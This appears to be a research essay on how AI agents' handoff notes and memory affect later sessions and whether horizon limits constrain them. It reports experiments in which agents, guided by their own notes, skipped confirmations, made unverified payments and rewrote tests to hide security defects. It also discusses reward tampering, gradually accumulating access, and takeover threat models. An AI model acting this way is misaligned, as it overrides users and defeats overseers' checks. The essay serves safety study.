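To test whether a handoff writer cares about later sessions, an experiment would have to make writing a good handoff reduce the writer's own reward and benefit only a later session. Existing experiments on delayed reward don't do both. LaMer, for example, scored lower on first attempts at Minesweeper and Webshop, but those attempts were part of the same scored trial as the later ones.

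In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can take 1 point at any step, which ends the episode, or wait until the end of 20 steps and get 2. Waiting shows patience, but an agent that cared only about the current episode would also wait, because both rewards fall inside it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses more realistic delays. Its agents make day-to-day business decisions, and delivering less than a customer ordered can reduce that customer's orders weeks later. These decisions trade off the present and future of one business, rather than one session's reward against another's.

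*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asks a model to choose between rewards of different sizes and delays. It represents the value of a reward r after a delay t as

V(t) = λ(t) × r(t)

where λ is the weight the model gives to that delay. If λ is 1 for today and 0.5 for next month, the model should prefer 60 points today to 100 next month. This measures how patient a model's stated choices are, but a patient model might still refuse to give up its own reward for a session that it regards as someone else.

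Liu's chain of players is probably the easiest of these designs to adapt. Each agent writes its note after its own life has ended, so even a careful note uses up none of its moves. A researcher could instead make the agent use some of its moves to write, and train and score each life separately. If the agent gave up moves to write a good note when another player was coming, but not when it knew it was the last, habit wouldn't explain the difference. To distinguish a wish to see this game solved from a more general concern, the researcher could have the next player start a different game in which the same lesson would help.

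## Can a session shape later ones without caring about them?

A session can shape later ones without caring about them, because its motives can affect them only through the notes and files it leaves behind. In recent experiments, agents wrote notes after harmless chores, and later sessions that read those notes skipped safety checks and weakened correct tests. An agent that cared only about its own session could leave the same notes and do the same damage.

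Suppose the password-reset agent asks before deleting an old test account, and the user tells it not to ask. The agent records this as a general preference. A month later, another session reads the note and deletes customer records without asking. The first session could have led to this without having any aim for the second.

### Permission for a small chore

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case on five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model carried out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, in one of six phrasings. The model then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

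The researchers then started a fresh session with the note loaded automatically and gave the agent a simulated task with much higher stakes. In 200 of these tasks, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed a problem. The instructions told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

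In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A later session was tasked with applying a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied it in all ten runs with the note and held off in all ten runs without it.

The table shows how often each Claude model acted without asking in the 200 tasks where it should have asked. Each figure is the average of the published rates for coding and everyday tasks.

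| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks, even though every chore involved coding. They also led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to skip checks that the models could have run themselves and that the user had never asked them to skip.

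Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original session justified a behavior, and sc(m) the situations covered by the wording of the memory. When an agent wrongly applies the behavior in situation x, which lies outside sc(H), either

- x is in sc(m), so the agent followed a note that was too broad; or
- x is not in sc(m), so the agent stretched the memory while acting on it.

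Suppose skipping confirmation is appropriate only for the original chore, c₀. An agent that follows its notes literally will skip confirmation only when it should if the note reads "skip confirmation for c₀". If the note omits "for c₀", the agent will also wrongly skip confirmation on every other task.

Both kinds of error occurred. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Transcripts also raised the rate of unsafe actions, even though a transcript can't be broader than the session it records. Even notes the judge rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

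A user's request to prioritize speed on one chore had a similar effect. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that chore. After reading one of the notes, Sonnet 4.6 changed a login system to admit people without verification whenever the identity service timed out.

### Repairs that taught the wrong lesson

The second experiment began with legitimate repairs to tests. A function had changed on purpose, its old test now failed, and the agent couldn't edit the function, so the right repair was to update the test. Each agent did ten such repairs and maintained a note as it worked. The agents typically noted that the code was frozen and that they should update any test that didn't match it.

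Another 50 cases reversed the situation. The test was correct and the frozen code had a defect, often in a security safeguard. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The table shows how often it changed the test so that the test no longer caught the defect.

| Model | No memory | Transcripts of the repairs | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
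| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.6 hid the defect in 36% of runs without memory and 96% with a note. For most of the Claude models, the transcripts did no harm, so the harm came from condensing ten repairs into a rule. The exact rates depend on only six notes per model. Opus 4.8's rate was 8% after five repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, which probably reflects differences between notes more than the amount of experience.

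One defect gave any unknown user role administrator rights. With notes, the five Claude models hid it in 33 of 60 runs, and in 30 of those they rewrote the test so that it passed only if an unknown role could delete things. If an agent in a later session fixed the permission check, this test would fail, and the agent might conclude that its fix was wrong. The harm could then continue through the test in the codebase, even if someone deleted the note.

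Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The repair notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. Part of Opus 4.8's increase came from it finishing more runs within the message limit, because unfinished runs counted as not cheating. Among finished runs, its rate still rose from 60% to 95%.

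These experiments show that harmless sessions can cause harmful behavior later, but not how often they do. The researchers scripted the sessions and chose later tasks where the lesson didn't apply. They also loaded each note automatically, whereas a deployed agent might have to find it among many others.

### Claims that become memories

A user's opinion can also become an agent's working assumption. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,600 tasks and ran it on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The harness then erases the conversation but keeps any notes the agent chose to write, and the agent answers three neutral questions in a new chat.

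In one example, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a method of cataloging and keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalog every item.

Agents saved the claim in 20% to 73% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 10% to 54% in OpenClaw, depending on the model. The rate also depended heavily on how the user presented the claim. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims presented as notes the user had written, but 23% of those presented as passing opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims presented as procedures and 7% of opinions. When agents had agreed to remember or apply a claim, they saved it 69% of the time.

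Agents also changed claims as they saved them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, which gave it more authority than the user did. In 25%, the agent left out that the claim came from the user.

The main measure, downstream failure, averages four signs that a later answer relies on the claim, such as siding with it or treating it as fact. The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. When the later questions were about a different subject, the rates were 43.4% and 17.8%. The newest models failed less often, but saving a claim still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

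Agents chose which claims to save, so they may have saved the ones they were already inclined to accept. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because among runs of the same task, those in which the agent had saved the claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often. An intervention on one model, MiniMax-M3, also suggests that the notes contribute to failure. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving in Hermes-Agent from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs, and failure from 35.3% to 29.3%.

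### Outdated notes and missing rules

A note that is accurate and suitably narrow when written can still cause trouble later. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks they could rarely complete without experience from an earlier task, then changed how the tools worked. Between 60% and 73% of the agents' memory files still recorded the old usage. When the experience was out of date, agents succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation and 26% with ten, apparently because they relied on the experience more. When it was still valid, they succeeded at least 97% of the time.

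A session can also affect its successor by leaving something out of its summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and let them compact their context repeatedly. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. The agents could recover their goal and progress from files, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

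An agent that cared only about finishing its task might well write such a summary, since a rule against copying code doesn't help it finish.

### Can values spread through memory?

The experiments so far mostly cover a single step, in which one session writes a note and another reads it. Some AI safety researchers worry that over longer chains, notes could gradually change what an agent's sessions value. This concern is based mainly on argument rather than experiments.

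*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that developers have a strong incentive to give agents lasting memory, because agents without it are less useful, just as people who can't learn on the job are hard to employ. In Herd's view, most of what an agent remembers only helps it pursue the goals it already has, but some new beliefs change what those goals mean in practice. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. Later sessions would have the same stated values but apply them very differently. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones.

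Memory keeps some notes longer than others. Suppose an agent tidies its notes every week, and each time a note has a 0.95 chance of surviving if many sessions use it and a 0.6 chance if few do (these numbers are invented). After ten weeks, a widely used note has about a 60% chance of still being there, and a rarely used one has less than 1%. "This user doesn't want to be asked" applies to almost any task, so it would tend to outlast a note about one server's settings. This can happen without any session planning it, even if the note is bad advice.

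Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* mainly concerns a more deliberate kind of spread. If an agent comes to want long-term influence, it has a reason to write notes that make later sessions want the same thing, so such values are especially likely to persist. An agent with no interest in later sessions would have no such reason. But the essay also allows that values could spread somewhat unintentionally. Redwood's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, adds that an agent might continue a bad tendency it finds in a shared codebase.

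The closest experimental evidence concerns mistakes, not values. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent follows a faulty rule, the resulting error enters the record of its work, and the agent later derives a new faulty rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the record or the new rule. The researchers found that flawed rules were associated with later flawed rules, which is consistent with this loop but doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

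Another memory tested keeps records of past work but after each task discards any advice drawn from them. It beat a memory of saved rules in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, which supports keeping records instead of rules. But the method also used a new way of choosing what advice to generate, so escaping the loop may not explain the gain.

Memory can also weaken an agent's safety behavior over many tasks. In one set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models sometimes behaved unsafely with accumulated experience but never without memory. In a simulated service job, an agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The paper suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such changes.

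None of this shows an agent acquiring a new long-term value and passing it on. Redwood called that risk speculative in its first essay. In the follow-up, it considered the spread of values during deployment the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims, but still quite unlikely with the systems of the time.

### Reading and deleting the notes

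The best reply to these worries is that today's notes are text, so a developer can read them, delete them, or run the agent without them, even if the agent's goals are unknown. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when an agent's memory is unlimited and unreadable, as it might be if the agent learned by changing its own parameters.

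The Alignment Forum page for *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also includes a prediction that selection among text memories will be "less intense and more benign" than reinforcement learning. The prediction seems plausible for notes that a developer clears regularly.

A handoff limited to one task is safer still. Redwood is concerned about memory that persists across many tasks, and Herd thinks summaries of a task's state raise fewer concerns than other kinds of memory. If the harness deletes the password-reset agent's notes when the feature ships, they can't affect next month's project.

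Reading the notes is not a fully reliable check. Liang and colleagues found in their experiments that narrow-looking notes were nearly as harmful as broad ones, so they recommend also testing how an agent behaves with its notes. A reviewer who sees only a summary also can't tell which rules it omits. Agents leave traces in many other places too. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* says that bad behavior has to spread through channels developers could observe, such as memory files and shared code, but that developers don't monitor all of these channels and probably won't, partly because of cost and privacy.

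Correcting notes helps, but asking the agent to forget them may not remove them. Mao and colleagues had users of MiniMax-M3 ask the agent to correct or delete a saved claim. After two such requests, the failure rate in Hermes-Agent fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. However, 75% of the saved claims were still in the notes in some form. Taking the claim back in conversation helped less. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified helped most on later questions about the same subject, where the failure rate fell from 36.3% to 27.8%.

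Deleting all the notes also deletes the lessons that would help later sessions. In *Experience Rot*, agents without the earlier experience completed only 3% to 10% of the tasks that needed it. Deleting the notes also doesn't undo the work that agents did while following them. A developer can clear the password-reset agent's notes once the feature ships but has to keep its code and tests. A test that the agent rewrote to accept a bug would still mislead later sessions.

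## Does any limit on an agent's horizon still mean anything?

For an agent trained with compaction, the end of the scored task usually still limits what training rewards, although the end of a context window no longer does. How much safety this limit provides depends on how long the task is and what the agent can reach while it works.

### Four places to draw the line

A developer who wants an agent with a short horizon could try to limit that horizon to the context window, the session, the scored task or the deployment (the whole period in which people use the model).

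| Limit | Who sets it | Does training credit effects past it? | Do handoffs cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model's developer sets the maximum, and the harness decides when to compact or reset | Yes, if several windows share a final score | Yes, through summaries and files |
| Session | The harness or the user | Usually not, though some memory-writing models get credit across sessions | Yes, through notes and code |
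| Scored task | Whoever designs the training | Not directly | Yes, if notes or code remain after scoring |
| Deployment | The company that releases and withdraws the model | Not unless the company uses the results to train or select a later model | Yes, if the next model inherits the notes or code |

An agent's work can continue after its session ends. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a Mac mini that starts a Claude Code session five times a day. In each session, the agent sorts through reported issues, repairs failing builds, adds features and submits the changes for Holloran to review. The next session starts from whatever Holloran has merged. At that rate, five months comes to about 750 sessions, and the sequence can continue for as long as Holloran leaves the machine running.

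An outside observer can find it hard to tell where the scored task, and so the incentivized episode, ends. Redwood Research points out that work from several transcripts belongs to one episode if it earns a single reward, and that a developer who separately rewards an agent for checking its finished work has created a new episode.

Agents often receive no score in deployment. Redwood considers it unclear how an agent that wants reward would behave without one. It might act as if it were still in training, in which case the old task limit would carry over. Or it might treat the whole deployment as one long episode, which would make seizing control a more plausible way to get a high reward.

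### Can short horizons add up to a long plan?

If an agent uses each context window to help the next one, it might carry out a long plan across many windows without looking far ahead in any of them. A small example with invented numbers shows when this works.

Suppose a job takes three windows. Writing a handoff costs the agent 1 point in its own window and gains 3 points in the next. One model does all the work, but it helps to call it Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3, according to the window. Agent 3 is last, so it has nobody to write for. Let h₁ be 1 if Agent 1 writes a handoff and 0 if it doesn't, and let h₂ do the same for Agent 2. Leaving out whatever the windows would earn anyway, their results are

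u₁ = −h₁

u₂ = 3h₁ − h₂

u₃ = 3h₂

The developer can score each agent in several ways:

| What the score includes | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own window | −h₁ | 3h₁ − h₂ | Neither writes a handoff |
| Its own window and the next | 2h₁ − h₂ | 3h₁ + 2h₂ | Both write one, but Agent 1 would prefer that Agent 2 didn't |
| Its own window and all later ones | 2h₁ + 2h₂ | 3h₁ + 2h₂ | Both write one, and they agree |

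The job gains 4 points overall under the two-window score, the same as when each agent gets credit for everything that comes later. The chain argument is correct here. Agent 1 gets no credit for window 3, but its handoff still starts a sequence that ends there.

The argument fails when an early sacrifice brings a benefit only much later. Suppose Agent 1 learns a fact that only Agent 3 will need. Agent 1 loses a point by recording it, Agent 2 loses a point by copying it into the next handoff, and Agent 3 gains six points from having it. The job as a whole would gain 4 points. But Agent 1's two-window score counts only the two losses, for a total of −2, so training discourages Agent 1 from recording the fact. Agent 2 would have had good reason to copy it, since its own score would include both its loss of 1 and Agent 3's gain of 6.

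This difference matters for safety. Giving up reward for many windows to collect a benefit at the end is like passing on the fact that only Agent 3 needs, and a two-window score gives an agent no incentive to do either. Gradually accumulating access is like the ordinary handoffs. If each agent could give up 1 point to get its successor slightly wider permissions worth 3 points, every agent except the last would do it. After 50 windows, the agent might have far more access than it had an incentive to plan for in any one window.

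It also matters whether Agent 1 gets credit for Agent 2's result or for Agent 2's score. The score already includes window 3. If S stands for the score, then

S₁ = u₁ + S₂ = u₁ + u₂ + S₃ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, training each window to leave its successor with the highest expected score would restore the agent's full horizon, even though each window's training seemed to reach only one window ahead.

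### What the first window would write

Under the two-window score, Agent 1 gets 1 point if Agent 2 writes a handoff and 2 points if it doesn't. The model would therefore learn to write handoffs that help Agent 2 with its work but discourage it from writing one for Agent 3. In the password-reset task, the note might explain the time-zone mismatch, then advise Agent 2 to build the page and skip the progress file.

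Following this advice would lower Agent 2's score from 5 to 3 and the gain for the whole job from 4 to 2. An agent that cared only about its own score would ignore the advice, but agents often follow the notes they inherit, as later sessions did in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

If each agent gets credit for everything that happens after it, Agent 1 scores 4 when both agents write handoffs and 2 when only Agent 1 does. Its best note would remind Agent 2 to update the progress file and would include the fact that only Agent 3 needs. The effective horizon is then the whole chain. In this example, the conflict between the note's writer and its reader exists only under the shorter horizon.

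Economists call preferences like Agent 1's time-inconsistent. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains that with consistent preferences, your future choices match what you now want your future self to choose. People are often inconsistent. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

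Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which horizons avoid this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent acting at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t from k onward

In other words, the agent can scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it can't change their proportions.

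The two-window score fails this test, because Agent 1 gives windows 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, while Agent 2 gives them weights of 1 and 1. Giving agents credit for everything later does pass, because both agents use weights of 1 and 1. A discount factor of 0.5 per window also passes, because Agent 1's weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and Agent 2's are twice as large, at 1 and 0.5.

A limit of "this window and the next" moves forward as the agent works, because each new window has a next one. A limit of "until the tests run on this feature" stays where it is, and so does a fixed end date. This is a reason to limit the agent's horizon to the scored task instead of a set distance ahead.

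A moving limit can also cause endless delay. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent that looks two steps ahead can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step and take 2/3. It waits, but then waiting another step would bring 3/4, so it waits again, and it keeps doing this without ever collecting a reward. A coding agent with this kind of horizon might never ship a feature, because a slightly better version would always be one window away. Lattimore and Hutter think serious cases are rare among game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, probably because most games don't offer rewards like these.

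An agent that knows its later selves will disagree with it can treat them as opponents in a game. Lattimore and Hutter note that it might benefit from giving up some reward to commit itself to a plan. In a chain of AI agents, an early session could therefore try to control later ones, even though a short horizon was meant to remove any reason to do so.

Scoring each window alone might not prevent handoffs either if each agent expects its predecessor to reason as it does, a possibility *Open Problems with Myopia* raises. In the three-window example, Agent 2 would lose 1 point by writing a handoff and gain 3 from Agent 1's, so the trade looks good. But Agent 2 has already seen whether Agent 1 left a handoff, and writing one now won't change that. It would write one only if it kept bargains it would have wanted to make beforehand.

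### A short horizon in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose short horizon provably removes its incentive to seek outside power, given certain assumptions. Nobody could run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The design is still useful because it shows what the safety argument requires.

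An agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has no connection to the outside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

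BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize its total reward for the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but the operator can't do it until the door opens. By then the episode's rewards are final, so power outside the room can't raise them.

This shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe it. The agent learns how its world works from experience, and more than one theory may fit. Its reward might be the number the operator gives, or it might be whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. The two theories make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second theory has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that even if a diagram of an agent's situation shows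 no incentive for bad behavior, the agent isn't guaranteed to behave well.

Their solution is to make BoMAI favor theories in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Predicting what happens in the room should take less memory than predicting what happens both inside and outside. If a theory needs m units of memory during an episode, its initial probability is proportional to

βᵐ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the more heavily BoMAI penalizes theories that need a lot of memory.

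Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory that does give it such a reason needs more memory than the true theory. They offer modest evidence for this assumption: among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simple environments, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

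The guarantee holds only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They admit this part of the argument is informal.

BoMAI also plans using only the theory it considers most probable. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that this might keep it from acting on doubts about where or when it exists. A commenter objects that this restriction wouldn't help if the agent thought it was probably in a simulation.

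The guarantee also doesn't make BoMAI's answers correct. The agent has an incentive to convince the operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again in a later episode, and the agent has no incentive to stop them.

BoMAI remembers every earlier episode and uses what it learned to predict the next one, so information crosses each boundary freely, as it would with a perfect handoff. The safety argument still works because rewards from later episodes never count toward actions in earlier ones. A limit on an agent's horizon can therefore still be useful when handoffs cross it, as long as credit for later rewards doesn't cross it too and the agent can't use the outside world to change its own score.

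### What a coding agent lacks

An agent working in a repository meets few of BoMAI's other conditions. Cohen and colleagues wrote BoMAI's goal into its algorithm, but a language model acquires its aims through training, and nobody can yet confirm that those aims don't extend past the point where scoring ends.

The coding agent usually doesn't work in a sealed room, either. The password-reset agent might run commands, install packages and send test emails from its first few minutes. These actions can affect other systems in ways that change the agent's score before the episode ends. If it gained extra computing power in the first hour, it could use that power to pass the tests in the third. An agent that cared only about the current episode would therefore still have an incentive to gain outside power.

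BoMAI's rewards are final before anyone can act on its advice, whereas a coding agent's reward may depend on what a user thinks of the finished feature hours later, when the code is already in use. If the agent can edit the tests, it may also be able to change its score directly.

A developer could recreate part of the arrangement by giving the agent a copy of the repository on a machine with no network connection and finalizing the score before anyone merged the code. The agent could keep its notes between tasks, as BoMAI keeps its memories, though the notes could still mislead later sessions. Holloran's setup has something like the door, because Holloran reviews the agents' changes before merging them, but the room isn't sealed, because the agents work with online repositories.

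Full isolation would also make many coding agents less useful. For instance, the password-reset agent couldn't check whether a real email service accepts its messages.

### Has the limit only moved?

Someone who still values short horizons could accept all this and argue that compaction has only extended the agent's horizon from the end of the context window to the end of the task. Training still doesn't reward open-ended aims, such as influence over next year's projects.

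Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* supports part of this view. It argues that agents that mainly want to score well, or to achieve something closely related, are notably safer than agents that want long-term power. Many of them wouldn't care what happens years from now, so they would be less likely to sabotage future models. They also can't wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, so they would have to do it during the current task, when developers may notice. And if two sessions don't share a reward, an agent in one has no obvious reason to cover up misconduct in the other.

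The agent's interests might even be narrower than the task. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that cares only about the credit its current action receives. When one final score determines the credit for every action, this agent does the same work as one that cares about the whole task. But taking over in a single action would be nearly impossible, and the agent wouldn't necessarily cooperate with itself across actions. Redwood isn't very reassured by this, because it thinks the arguments that such cooperation would be difficult are fragile.

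The main objection is that tasks are becoming too long for the limit to rule out much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of around five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

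METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the length would reach a full work year in about 20 months.

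These figures don't translate directly into the length of an episode, because an agent may finish a week of human work in much less time, and developers choose how much of the work to score at once. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task agents can handle in real research. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

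Some agents already work for days. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a harness that produced a first-person shooter through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, while keeping a history of the project's versions. If a developer trained an agent on projects like this and gave each project a single score, the agent would have days in which extra computing power, wider permissions or freedom from interruption could raise its score. An agent with a three-week horizon has no reason to plan for next year, but it has time for much of the behavior that short horizons were supposed to prevent.

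Redwood doesn't expect a short horizon to be enough for very capable agents. An agent with a modest, near-term goal might still take control if it found that more reliable than trusting people to give it what it wanted. It might also adopt a longer-term aim during deployment, for example after receiving an unusually ambitious task, or after noticing that nobody was scoring it and having to work out what it wanted. Redwood expects longer-term aims to displace shorter ones once they appear, for the same reason it expects them to spread through notes.

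The task limit seems most valuable when the task is short and the agent can't reach much outside it. A week spent on a sealed copy of a repository could be safer than an hour with access to a company's live systems, because BoMAI's safety depends on isolating the agent as well as limiting its horizon. For a project that takes weeks and needs live access, the limit would exclude only the most distant plans, so developers would have to rely much more on restricting and monitoring what the agent does.

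Developers can also make the tasks smaller. Redwood suggests that a company could divide the work among many agents, giving one of them a small budget to make a particular part of training more efficient, instead of asking an agent to advance AI capabilities in general. It expects these agents to collaborate less well, much as bureaucracy makes organizations less efficient. Handoffs would probably get worse too, unless the developer rewarded them separately, for example based on a reader's approval.
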